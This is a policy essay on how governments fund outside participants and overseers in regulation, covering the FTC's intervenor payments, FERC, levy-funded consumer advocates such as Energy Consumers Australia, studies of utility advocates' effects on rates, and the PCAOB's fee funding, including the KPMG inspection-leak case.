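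The FTC would not pay for information that it already had or expected to receive. In the used-car proceeding, the Center for Auto Safety and Americans for Democratic Action offered to search about 50,000 complaints from car owners and report on those about used cars. The FTC refused because the record already contained many complaints and it had paid another group for a similar search. This saved money, but applicants could rarely know what the staff planned to put into the record. When the FTC made the same objection to the Center's work on mobile homes, the Center asked how it could prove that its evidence was new without seeing the staff's. The rule also made it harder to pay anyone to check the staff's work by repeating it. Ayres and Braithwaite later treated such checks as one of the main reasons for having a third party.

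Industry lawyers used the hearings to question whether the groups represented anyone. A witness for San Francisco Consumer Action, which had 3,200 paying members, testified on eyeglass advertising. Under cross-examination, she said a study team of about twenty people had worked out the group's position without an election. Boyer thinks it would make no sense to require members to vote on every issue in a rulemaking. He would instead require a group to raise a substantial share of its income from members or the public and to tell them what positions it had taken, so that they could leave if they disagreed.

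The payments brought in consumer representatives, at least one of whom attended most of the hearings in 13 of the first 14 proceedings. Boyer found that paid participants performed as competently as unpaid ones, but he could not tell whether they had changed the final rules, because no objective measure of influence exists. His main data end in January 1979, too early for him to examine the children's advertising case in detail. According to Reason, the presiding official in that case found serious flaws in a survey by the Community Nutrition Institute, which had received more than $40,000 and hired a polling company to conduct the survey.

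### The other thirteen agencies

The FTC's programme was the best known, but Tobias describes payments for many other kinds of work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration funded participants in fourteen proceedings, mostly about safety standards. The State Department paid private advisers to join US delegations at trade and aviation talks, and a commission on air quality covered the expenses of people who attended its workshops. Five agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), tried the idea only once.

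The CPSC, which regulates dangerous household products, paid many individuals and groups to participate over nine years. The 1972 law that created it allowed one form of payment, a contribution to the costs of outsiders who developed safety standards for it. It paid for other kinds of participation under its general power to spend money on its work, and in 1978 it published interim rules for a temporary programme. Tobias chose to study the CPSC because it had paid for so many different tasks, and because memories of the work were fading and other evidence was disappearing. Few of the other programmes had been evaluated, so any judgement about the federal experience depends heavily on the FTC's record.

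### Could an agency pay without permission?

Congress expressly authorised only a few agencies to pay participants: the FTC in 1975, the EPA in 1976 (for some proceedings on toxic chemicals), the State Department in 1977 and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in 1978. Most of the other agencies that paid participants relied on the view that an agency could do so if it needed their help to do its job.

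That view came from the Comptroller General, who heads the office that watches federal spending for Congress. The FTC asked in 1971 whether it could pay the costs of participants who had no money. The Comptroller General said yes the following year, and later rulings extended the answer to ten more bodies, including the CPSC. The Comptroller General reasoned that Congress gives agencies money for "necessary expenses", and that paying a participant can be necessary if an agency cannot decide a case fairly without that participant's evidence. The agency had to find that the person could be expected to contribute substantially and could not take part without the money.

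*Alyeska* concerned making one party pay another's lawyers, so it did not settle whether agencies could pay participants from their own funds. In *Turner v. FCC* (1975), a federal appeals court applied the same principle to agencies and held that the FCC could not order one party to pay another's legal fees. An agency that spends its own money doesn't force anyone to pay an opponent, but it still needs a legal basis for the spending. That became the issue in *Greene County Planning Board v. FPC*.

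The case began with a plan for a high-voltage power line in Greene County, New York. The county's planning board and others asked that either the utility or the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, pay their costs. The commission said it had no authority to pay. In 1972, a federal appeals court declined to order payment without clearer instruction from Congress. The dispute returned to the court, and in 1977 its full bench ruled that only Congress, not the Comptroller General, could authorize the spending. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

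The Justice Department argued that the court had interpreted only the Federal Power Act, so other agencies remained free to decide for themselves. A trial judge in Washington accepted much the same argument the following year, in a dispute over how much weight packaged meat and poultry could lose before sale. The Department of Agriculture wanted stricter limits but had too little evidence on how they would affect consumers. It invited bids for a study at no more than $10,000 and received only one, for $60,000. It then negotiated a $23,536 contract with the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that an assistant secretary of the department had previously run.

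Meat producers and the US Chamber of Commerce sued to stop the payment. Flannery (1978), in *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Agriculture*, refused to block it. He noted that Congress had let the department spend "such sums as are necessary" to carry out the meat and poultry laws, and he deferred to the department's view that this covered information it could not otherwise get. He said *Greene County* was different because the agency in that case did not want to pay. The ruling was a weak precedent because he was deciding only whether to halt the payment before a trial, and found that the producers were unlikely to win.

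The facts of the case also helped the programmes' critics. The department had refused to accept evidence from the industry after 2 June, but then gave the consumer group until the end of August to finish its study. Flannery wrote that such discrimination would ordinarily be unacceptable, but he allowed it because the department promised to reopen the comment period if the study found something substantially different. The department's inspector general had found poor record-keeping but no improper action by the assistant secretary.

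In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Goyan* (1981), a second appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, sided with *Greene County* and held that the Food and Drug Administration could not run a reimbursement programme without authority from Congress. The two appeals courts had the stronger argument. If every agency already had an implied power to pay participants, Congress had little reason to grant that power expressly to the FTC and a few others, or to spend years debating bills that would have extended it to the whole government. None of those bills passed. After *Goyan*, an agency that paid participants without express authority ran a serious risk of losing in court, and an agency that did so when writing rules for AI would face the same risk.

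Some regulators had never wanted the power to pay participants. In 1976 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to fund intervenors, although the Comptroller General had said it could. It thought an unelected body should not use public money to support private viewpoints unless Congress had clearly told it to. The Environmental Law Reporter had called such funding "an idea whose time has come" that same year.

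### The attack on "kept critics"

John Gardner, a former head of the citizens' lobby Common Cause, had warned that paying an agency's potential critics could create "a class of kept critics" who might go easy on the agency. Senator Alan Simpson of Wyoming used the phrase to complain instead that the FTC was buying support for its own rules. By 1979 the FTC had angered many industries, above all with a proposal to restrict television advertising to children, and its opponents in Congress cited the funding programme as evidence of bias. A newspaper columnist called the programme a "slush fund".

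The critics' best statistic, from congressional testimony in 1979, was that supporters of more regulation had received 95% of the money the FTC distributed between November 1978 and May 1979. In the children's advertising case alone, they received 18 grants worth more than $133,000. FTC officials replied that the groups in that case agreed that something should be done but disagreed about what. Senator John Danforth also complained that groups in Washington and San Francisco had received 55.5% of the programme's money.

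The 95% figure is weak evidence of bias. The statute reserved the money for interests that would otherwise go unrepresented and could not afford to take part, and most opponents of a rule were companies that could pay for their own lawyers. They could also deduct the cost from their taxable income, as FTC chairman Michael Pertschuk pointed out. Even an honestly run programme would therefore have paid mostly supporters of regulation. Showing bias would require knowing how often the FTC turned down eligible applicants who opposed its rules, which the critics did not report. They had a better case on small businesses, which could be both poor and opposed to a rule, and which received little.

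Congress responded in 1980 by keeping the programme but limiting its payments. No participant could receive more than $75,000 for one rulemaking or $50,000 in one year, and a quarter of the fund had to go to small businesses. These limits would not have severely restricted the earlier programme, since lawyers' fees and related costs for all participants together had exceeded $75,000 in only two of the 17 proceedings. But the same law also restricted the FTC's power to make rules, and few new rules reached a hearing, so there was little left to fund. Reason calculated that the FTC had spent only $187,000 on participants since the middle of 1979, bringing the total to just under $2 million.

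The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had no interest in reviving the idea. Tobias attributes the end of the federal programmes to court rulings, a reaction against regulation, budget cuts and cautious officials. The FTC formally kept its authority to pay participants until Congress repealed it in the 1994 amendments to the FTC Act. Congress has also attached conditions, known as riders, to annual spending laws to forbid payments to intervenors. The law that funded the FTC and the CPSC for 2024 contained a rider that barred even planning a programme to compensate outside parties. Such riders normally expire with the spending law, so Congress has to keep renewing them.

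Politics explains more of the collapse than the programmes' faults do. The FTC had corrected many of its early mistakes before the attack peaked, and the payments ended across agencies with very different records. The faults did make the programmes harder to defend. An agency that chose which advocates to pay in a dispute over its own proposal would always invite suspicion, and because the programmes depended on annual funding, opponents could try to end the payments every year. Boyer also blames Congress for never saying whether it wanted expertise or broad participation, which let critics fault the FTC for whichever one it had neglected.

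### FERC's forty-year wait

FERC, which regulates interstate electricity transmission and natural gas pipelines, is a useful case because Congress blocked its compensation programme before the agency could make any mistakes in running it. A 1978 law provided for an Office of Public Participation within FERC and allowed compensation for intervenors on terms much like California's, provided that FERC also considered the proceeding significant.

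The spending law for the 1979 fiscal year stopped this at once by barring the use of Department of Energy funds to "pay expenses of, or otherwise compensate" intervenors. The advocacy group Public Citizen could later find only one person's testimony against the office, that of Joseph Swidler, who represented the utility Commonwealth Edison. Utility Dive (2021) reports that Swidler argued that funding intervenors meant funding delay. It isn't clear whether he influenced Congress.

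FERC became self-funded in 1986, through charges on the companies it regulates, but still did not set up the office. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen learned of the forgotten provision in the early 2000s and raised it with every FERC chair. His group filed a formal petition in 2016 and was preparing to sue when the pandemic began. He turned to Congress instead, and the spending law for 2021 directed FERC to report on how it would establish the office. FERC created it in June 2021 and appointed Elin Katz, who had led Connecticut's consumer advocate office, as its director.

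The office was to help FERC develop a rule on paying intervenors in 2022, but FERC had not adopted one by the end of 2024. Another obstacle is a rider Congress passed in 1992 that forbids using money from that year's energy and water spending law, or any later one, to pay intervenors. FERC recovers its costs from industry, but it gets permission to spend the money through those same annual laws, so the ban probably applies to it. The 2021 instruction doesn't clearly override the ban, because an office can explain FERC's procedures to landowners and tribes without paying for their lawyers. Slocum considers the payments essential because FERC can address only the issues that someone raises in a proceeding, and raising them takes money.

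## How do consumer advocates funded by an industry levy work?

FERC charges the companies it regulates but still needs Congress's permission to pay an intervenor. Some governments have instead created a separate consumer advocate and funded it through its own levy. Energy Consumers Australia (ECA), which represents households and small businesses in energy policy, gets about 94% of its income from such a levy. The energy companies that pay the levy do not choose ECA's board or its work, but ministers appoint the board.

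### From the retailer to the advocate

Australia's energy ministers set up ECA in 2015 as a non-profit company. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main electricity and gas markets, collects ECA's levy from energy retailers and passes it on. AEMO's *Budget and Fees FY26* put the sum for the 2025–26 financial year at A$15.28 million, of which A$11.58 million was to come from electricity and A$3.70 million from gas. Each electricity retailer pays according to how many small customers it supplies:

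weekly fee × 52 × small-customer connections = A$0.02058 × 52 × 10.82 million ≈ A$11.58 million

A retailer with a million small customers therefore pays A$20,580 a week, or A$1.07 million a year. If it passes on the full charge, each customer pays A$1.07 a year, plus 75 cents for a gas connection. AEMO does not set ECA's budget and refers questions about the amount to ECA.

The levy rose 48% in one year, from A$10.31 million. AEMO attributes this to a 43% increase in ECA's funding requirement and the need to recover a forecast deficit. An advocate that relied on voluntary contributions from retailers would struggle to get such an increase. The increase added only about 37 cents to a household's yearly electricity costs, so no customer has much reason to check whether the extra money is well spent, as Olson's theory would predict.

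Energy Consumers Australia's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows what the levy paid for in 2024–25. The organisation spent A$10.06 million, including A$4.85 million on its people and A$2.26 million on grants to other groups. It had 23 staff and made 48 submissions to governments and market bodies. It ended the year with a surplus of A$880,000, after a deficit of A$320,000 the year before.

### Four versions of the arrangement

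The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) does similar work for telephone and internet users. In Britain, the charity Citizens Advice represents energy consumers and also advises people on debt, benefits and other problems. Michigan's fund pays other groups to intervene in utility cases instead of employing its own advocates.

| | ECA | ACCAN | Citizens Advice, energy role | Michigan's fund |
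|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Company created by energy ministers | Non-profit body, with grants under the Telecommunications Act 1997 | Charity with statutory functions since 2014 | State law |
| Firms that pay | Energy retailers | Telecommunications carriers | Licensed energy companies | Energy utilities |
| Route of the money | Through AEMO | Through the federal government | Through the regulator, Ofgem, and the government | Through a state fund |
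| Who settles the amount | ECA budgets it; AEMO collects it | The federal government | The government | State law |
| Who chooses the board | Federal, state and territory energy ministers | ACCAN's members | The charity | The governor |
| Main use | Advocacy, research and grants | Advocacy, research and grants | Advocacy and advice | Grants to intervenors |

ACCAN's members can replace directors who stop representing them, the kind of internal check that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. ECA's only legal member, by contrast, is South Australia's energy minister, who acts on behalf of the other energy ministers. But ACCAN's elected board does not make it financially independent, because its money passes through the federal government, which decides how much to grant.

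### How Michigan's grants work

Michigan's board awards its grants before the cases are decided. Westbrook and colleagues call the usual form of such grants "pay-as-incurred", meaning the funded group submits approved expenses as it works.

Suppose a community group needs $60,000 for an expert on electricity rates. Unlike a California award, an up-front grant assures the group before it hires the expert that it can pay, and the group keeps the money even if the commission rejects the expert's argument. The fund, rather than the group, therefore bears the risk of paying for work that proves useless.

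The board has to judge proposals before the work is done, which favours applicants with a good record, as it did at the FTC. The board can ask for reports and refuse a second grant to a group that did poor work, but it will already have paid for the first.

The fund is also capped at $2.1 million a year, however many cases the utilities bring. If ten groups each ask for $300,000, the board must refuse some of them or cut every request by 30%. California's awards, by contrast, can grow with the number and complexity of cases. Westbrook and colleagues expect more large decisions as data centres and factories increase demand for electricity, so a fixed fund may cover a shrinking share of the work.

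Westbrook and colleagues credit ideas from intervenors in Michigan with roughly halving a proposed rise in residential rates. Checking this claim, like Consumer Watchdog's, would require knowing what the regulator's staff and the attorney general would have achieved without the intervenors.

### What a standing budget allows

An advocate with a standing budget can start work on an issue before a case begins. In 2024–25, ECA asked the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market rules, for four changes to the gas rules. It wanted to protect households that can't easily switch to electricity, which would otherwise pay an ever larger share of the gas network's costs as other customers leave. By June 2025 the commission had opened consultation on one of the four. An after-the-fact award could pay for such preparation only if a proceeding followed and the decision-maker valued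 the work.

Steady funding also pays for research and training that no single case would justify. ECA surveys more than 4,000 people in each wave of its research and publishes the results, which other advocates use. It trains people from other organisations in how energy decisions are made, and more than 150 attended its sessions that year. It also helps fund the St Vincent de Paul Society's record of household energy tariffs, which goes back to 2010.

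When a case arrives, the advocate already has staff who understand the subject. ECA commissioned modelling for a decision on what Jemena, a gas network company in New South Wales, could charge from 2025 to 2030. Jemena wanted to recover the cost of its pipes faster, before more customers left the network. ECA objected that this moved the cost onto households and small businesses. The regulator's final decision reduced the extra cost customers had to pay, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction was due to ECA, because the regulator makes its own assessment. ECA plans to reuse its method in similar cases.

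Without a standing advocate, groups that can already afford to participate may speak for consumers in general. Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario’s Energy Sector* (2016) reports that large industrial and commercial organisations dominated consumer representation before Ontario's energy regulator. Like households, their members wanted cheap energy, but their interests differed from those of households when the regulator divided costs between them.

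The weakness of a standing budget is that an advocate still receives it after a year of poor work. In California, by contrast, an intervenor has to explain what each batch of hours contributed. ECA reports on its own impact, but it also has an independent review every five years and gets annual feedback from a committee of other advocates. It acknowledges that its results are hard to separate from those of the groups it works with.

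A permanent advocate also forms long-term relationships. One ECA director used to lead the retail and wholesale markets team at the Australian Energy Market Commission, which now decides on ECA's proposals. Another director manages policy for St Vincent de Paul in Victoria. ECA also awards a scholarship in partnership with SA Power Networks, an electricity network company. These ties bring knowledge and are not evidence of wrongdoing, but in Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, long relationships like these make both cooperation and capture easier. The ties matter more when one organisation has a secure budget and smaller advocates depend on it for grants.

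### Do consumer advocates change rates?

The best statistical evidence comes from the United States, where 33 states created publicly funded consumer advocates for utility cases between 1970 and 2003. According to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, legislatures did so because customers had a lot at stake but could not realistically take part in complex proceedings. The Council also notes that some of these offices get their money from the state budget and others from charges to utilities. In 2009 an average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million.

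*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) examined 1,349 major rate reviews of 186 electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. It looked mainly at the allowed return on equity, the profit rate that a commission lets a utility's shareholders earn on their investment. This return averaged 13.5% over the period, when interest rates were often high.

Utilities usually choose when to ask for new rates, which complicates the comparison. A utility that expects strong opposition may wait until its costs have risen enough to give it a good case. The cases that commissions decide in states with advocates could therefore be unusually favourable to utilities, which would hide part of the advocates' effect. To deal with this, Fremeth and colleagues first estimated how likely each utility was to have a review in a given year. They then used that estimate to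 correct their model of the allowed return:

allowed return = a × advocate + b × advocate × market share + other factors + state effect + correction + error

"Advocate" is 1 if the state has an advocate and 0 otherwise, and market share is the utility's percentage of the state's electricity sales. The other factors include interest rates, fuel costs, state politics and the size of the commission's staff. The state effect accounts for anything about a state that doesn't change over time, so the estimate comes from changes in returns within states that created an advocate during the period.

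Fremeth and colleagues put a at −0.387 percentage points and b at −0.002. The average utility in the reviews had a market share of 30.85%, so the effect of an advocate was:

−0.387 − (0.002 × 30.85) ≈ −0.45 percentage points

For a utility that supplied a whole state, the reduction was 0.59 points. Utilities were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in a given year if the state had an advocate, perhaps because they controlled their costs better or put off requests they expected to lose.

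The average utility had $1.75 billion of equity in 2007, so a 0.45-point cut would have cost it about $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. That loss is several times an average advocate's budget. A household would have saved only $6.12 a year.

The estimated effect on how costs were divided between customers was much larger. Households normally pay more per unit of electricity than businesses do, and advocates were associated with a smaller gap. This saved an average household $42 a year, about seven times the saving from lower returns, but businesses paid for it rather than the utility's shareholders. Most advocates have a mandate to represent every class of customer, but elected politicians appoint many of them, which may give them a reason to favor households, whose members vote. The $42 estimate is also less reliable than the one for lower returns, because it depends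 on only three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007.

An Illinois case shows how an advocate can influence a utility's allowed return. In 2006 the state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert to challenge Commonwealth Edison's request for 11.0%. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission allowed 10.045%. That was almost a full percentage point below the request but only 0.145 points below the staff's recommendation. The statistical study does not need either baseline because it compares final decisions made with and without an advocate.

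### Why the states may not be comparable

Holburn and Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that rising fuel costs made a state more likely to create a consumer advocate, but that politics mattered more. Democrat-controlled governments were significantly more likely to create one when they were less sure of re-election. This pattern was strongest for advocates that represented only households. Holburn and Bergh argue that these governments wanted to protect a poorly organised group of supporters against whoever governed next.

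A government that creates an advocate may also appoint commissioners who favour consumers, in which case returns would fall even if the advocate did nothing. The state effect can't remove this bias, because it accounts only for what stays constant in a state, and here politics and institutions change together. Of the 16 states that created an advocate after 1980, 12 did so between 1981 and 1984, so for most of them the study has only a few years of data from before the change. Interest rates were moving sharply in those earlier years, so the estimate also depends on how well the study controls for them.

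Fremeth and colleagues tried to address the bias with an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a state more likely to have an advocate but has no other connection to the allowed return. They used whether the state had an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies and does not intervene in rate cases. With this method, the estimated effect of an advocate rose from 0.45 to 0.83 points, and they concluded that their main estimate might understate the effect.

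The instrument may have the same bias it was meant to remove. States with an ombudsman were expected to have more advocates because both may reflect stronger public support for consumer protection, but that support could also influence the commissioners directly. The larger estimate may then reflect this bias rather than a bigger effect.

The earlier paper *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions* also found lower returns and postponed reviews in states with advocates. It used the same kind of data on electric utilities, so it provides only limited independent confirmation. Advocates probably reduce returns somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

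The study also records only whether an office existed, not what it spent or whether it took part in a particular case, so it can't show whether a levy works better than a state budget. It doesn't establish that lower returns were better for customers in the long run either, since a utility that earns too little may invest less. Utilities may also respond to an advocate by building support of their own. Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2016) argue in *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* that firms invest more in such support as opposition in hearings grows.

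The results may not apply outside the US either. US commissions must base their decisions on the evidence before them, and a court can overturn a decision that ignores it. Fremeth and colleagues point out that Britain's regulators have much weaker duties to respond to an advocate's arguments, even when the advocate is well funded.

### Governments can redirect the levy

Britain has twice replaced the body that represents energy consumers, and energy companies have continued to fund the role. In 2008 the government merged Energywatch, which represented gas and electricity customers, with the postal consumers' body and the National Consumer Council to form Consumer Focus. In 2010 a new government announced that it would abolish Consumer Focus as part of a wider cut in the number of public bodies. Its energy work moved to Citizens Advice and Citizens Advice Scotland in 2014.

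The second change was defensible, because Citizens Advice already heard about people's billing problems through its local offices. But the levy protected only the function of representing consumers, so the organisation that performed it could still lose that role. Such an advocate has to worry about annoying ministers even if it has nothing to fear from the companies.

Ohio's legislature intervened more directly. Charges to utilities fund the state's Office of the Consumers' Counsel, but the legislature approves its budget. In 2011 legislators cut that budget and barred the office from running a call centre for consumer complaints. Because the money came from utilities, the cut saved money for them and their customers rather than for taxpayers. Fremeth and colleagues quote the office's own account of 2011, which lists among its successes the return of $43 million in excessive earnings to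 customers of one utility, American Electric Power. Legislators can therefore cut an advocate's budget even when it claims large savings for the public.

US states seem to rarely abolish their consumer advocates. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had done so, and observed that states that changed the law had often strengthened the advocate's powers. This fits Holburn and Bergh's idea that legislatures create advocates to constrain later legislatures, although the cut in Ohio shows that a later legislature can weaken an office without closing it.

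In Australia, the pressure has come from Parliament. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final Report*, a Senate committee recommended that energy ministers commission an independent review of ECA's board and create a second advocacy body for consumer energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels and home batteries. Either step could make ECA more responsive to consumers, or more cautious about criticising the ministers who appoint its board. So far, ECA has publicly criticised official policy, repeatedly saying that the Default Market Offer, a regulated cap on some electricity prices, does not work well for consumers. Federal, state and territory ministers appoint the board together, which gives ECA some protection because no single minister can easily fill it with allies.

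## Has fee funding kept the US audit overseer independent?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US listed companies, but gets most of its money from a fee on those companies. The fee protects the board well from pressure by the companies, because a company that refuses to pay puts its own audited accounts at risk. The fee did not stop one audit firm from hiring the board's inspectors and using their confidential information. It also gives the board little protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that approves the board's budget and appoints its members.

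Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, both audited by Arthur Andersen. Until then the profession had largely overseen itself. An association of audit firms funded the profession's main outside overseer, the Public Oversight Board, and in 2000 the association refused to pay for a special review of whether firms were following the rules on independence from their clients.

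The PCAOB's funding does not depend on the firms' consent. It is legally a private non-profit corporation but operates under the SEC's authority (Federal Register, 2006). It registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley reserves two of the board's five seats for accountants and bars accountants from the other three.

### How the fee works

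Section 109 of the Act (*§ 7219. Funding* in the U.S. Code) funds the board through an "accounting support fee" on listed companies and on broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. Congress does not vote on the amount. Fines go to scholarships for accounting students, so the board cannot increase its budget by fining more auditors.

Audit firms also pay registration and annual fees, but these are small. According to the PCAOB's *Annual Fee*, the largest firms each pay $100,000 a year, about 0.03% of the board's 2026 budget, and most firms pay $500. The listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor, a conflict of interest that researchers have studied through experiments in other industries, but the company has no say in who inspects the auditor.

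The fee is a pro rata assessment based on market value:

company's share = total fee on companies × (company's average market value ÷ average market value of all paying companies)

Each company's value is its monthly average over the previous calendar year. Under the PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding*, companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing. Investment companies, such as mutual funds, pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and only a tenth of their value counts in the formula.

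In 2026 the fee on companies totals $280.3 million. Suppose the market value of all the payers, after that discount for funds, is $60 trillion. A company with an average value of $30 billion would then owe:

$280.3 million × ($30 billion ÷ $60,000 billion) = $140,150

The board rounds this to $140,200. A mutual fund of the same size would pay about $14,000. A company worth $100 million would pay $500, and one worth $3 trillion would pay about $14 million, or 5% of the total.

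Large companies have carried most of the cost from the start. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Notifies Public Companies What Oversight Will Cost* reports that when the board sent its first invoices in 2003, it expected the 1,000 largest payers to provide about 87% of the money. Nearly 62% of the companies and funds would pay $1,000 or less.

### Could a company use the fee as leverage?

There is no well-known case of a company withholding the fee to influence an inspection, and the rules would make it a poor strategy. Payment is due 30 days after the invoice, after which the board charges 6% annual interest. While a payment is overdue, the company's auditor generally may not sign an unqualified opinion, the statement that the accounts are fairly presented. A company that urgently needs the opinion for an SEC filing can get a short exception, but only once for each year's fee. After 90 days the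 board may report the company to the SEC.

The company with the $140,200 bill would therefore risk its access to the stock market to deprive the board of 0.05% of the fee. It can appeal if it thinks the board has classified it wrongly or miscalculated its share, but not because it thinks inspections are too strict. Its auditor may keep working while the appeal is pending. If the company wins, the board does not charge the difference to other companies.

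Companies have a better chance of influencing the total. They can lobby the SEC for a cheaper board, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, is receptive. Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, wrote that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" and warned against excessive burdens on businesses. A company could want a smaller board because it dislikes the fee or because stricter inspections make its audits more expensive. In either case, it has to persuade a government agency, and a cut would apply to every payer.

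### How KPMG got the inspection plans

In 2013, PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, an associate director at the PCAOB who had helped inspect the firm. According to the SEC's findings in Institutional Investor's *SEC*, Sweet copied inspection plans to his own computer before he left.

The plans were valuable because inspectors review only a sample of a firm's work. A firm that carries out 1,000 audits and knows which 50 the inspectors will choose can correct the files for those 50 and get an excellent result, while leaving the other 950 as they were.

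Sweet's former colleagues kept giving him information. SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules* describes how Cynthia Holder, who led inspections at the board, gave him his old notes and later other material. While she sought a job at KPMG herself, she withdrew from matters involving the firm, as someone with a conflict of interest should, but she could still get the information. KPMG offered her a job in July 2015. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the board, later passed confidential plans to her after learning that he would not get a promotion.

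The SEC charged six accountants in January 2018, alleging in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) that KPMG partners had used the plans to revise their audit files. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating on training exams. In 2022 the PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. It was the largest penalty the board had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

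A judge later threw out the criminal convictions, including those of three people who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*. In 2022 an appeals court had held, in an unrelated case, that advance information about a planned regulation was not government property. Prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved the inspection plans were "property" either, as King & Spalding explain. The reversal mostly depended on the meaning of property in fraud law and gives no reason to doubt that the leak happened.

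KPMG could not have threatened to cut the board's income, which it did not control, but it could offer jobs to the board's staff. The board needs people who understand large audits, and they come mostly from the large audit firms, which may later want to hire them back. Sarbanes-Oxley lets the board pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector, which reduces the incentive to move but does not remove it. Banning staff from joining an inspected firm for some years after they leave the board would address the problem more directly, although it could also deter good auditors from becoming inspectors.

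### What the SEC can do with the budget

The board may collect the fee only after the SEC approves both the fee and the budget it funds. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes nearly a year of exchanges before the approval. The board sent an outline of its plans in March 2025 and received guidance, then submitted a preliminary budget for the SEC's staff to examine. The SEC responded with a "passback" letter on 26 November. The board adopted its budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

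| | 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Accounting support fee | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
| Chair's salary | About $323,000 | −52% |
| Other members' salaries | About $317,000 | −42% |
| Staff at the end of the year | 817 | −5.4% |

Of the $306.0 million, $280.3 million falls on companies and $25.7 million on broker-dealers.

The pay cuts show how much the SEC influences the board's budget before voting on it. As an SEC commissioner in 2007, Atkins opposed the board's budget over pay. In July 2025, as SEC chairman, he said he expected the SEC to consider board members' pay when it reviewed the next budget. In October the board proposed cutting its members' pay by 20%, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). In December the board voted unanimously for the much larger cuts.

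These cuts save about $1.3 million a year, 3% of the total reduction in the budget, so they make almost no difference to the companies that pay the fee. They could matter more for recruitment, especially since the budget also reduced the salaries of the most highly paid staff. Atkins argues that the lower pay fits the ethos of public service. A salary of more than $300,000 is still high for a public official, but it may not attract a senior partner at an audit firm.

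The overall budget cut was less drastic than it looked. George Botic, then the board's acting chair, pointed out in the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* that the new budget was only 3.7% below the board's estimated 2025 spending. Christina Ho, a departing member, wanted a larger cut. According to *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025), she said the board had underspent by an average of more than 7% a year since 2018. An overseer with a guaranteed income can easily ask for more than it needs, so someone has to check its budget, but the SEC can use that check to press for a weaker board.

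### Why a federal spending cut applied to private fees

Under the Act, the fees are not public monies and do not need Congress's approval, but the board has still been subject to sequestration, the automatic cuts to federal spending under the Budget Control Act of 2011. The White House's Office of Management and Budget determined that the 2011 law covers the board, and the SEC repeats this in its order without giving the reasoning. This is probably because federal budget accounting generally treats money raised under legal compulsion as government money, even when a private corporation collects it.

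Sequestration withholds part of the board's budget for a year and then releases it. In 2026 the board had to hold back 5.7% of its budget, or $20.6 million, but it could spend the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025. The SEC reduced the fee by the $2.2 million difference. In 2025 the board had to trim its spending plan because it held back $0.9 million more than was released from 2024, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2024). These amounts are small, but they show that a levy can be subject to the government's budget rules even if it is called private.

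### Who can dismiss the board?

Congress originally tried to protect the board's members as well as its funding. The SEC appointed them but could remove them only for good cause, such as abusing their authority. An advocacy group called the Free Enterprise Fund and a small Nevada accounting firm that the board had inspected challenged this arrangement in court.

In 2010, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* that the president had too little control over the board's members, who enforce federal law. The SEC could remove them only for good cause, and the parties agreed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court struck down the board members' protection but left the board and its powers in place. The SEC has since been able to dismiss a member without giving a reason.

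The SEC used its power to dismiss board members in 2021, when it removed the chair, William Duhnke, a few months after a new president took office. After the 2025 change of administration, the SEC chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from the accounting firm EY, as chair and appointed three other new members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such replacements have also followed earlier changes of president. Members serve staggered terms, which would normally stop one administration from choosing them all, but this does little if the SEC can dismiss members before their terms end.

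Congress also came close to abolishing the board. A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have moved the board's powers to the SEC, but legislators removed it before the bill passed, according to CFO Dive. Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting at Montclair State University and had expected the board to disappear, told CFO Dive that the board would survive in a diluted form. A compulsory fee cannot protect an overseer from abolition, because Congress can repeal the law that requires the fee.

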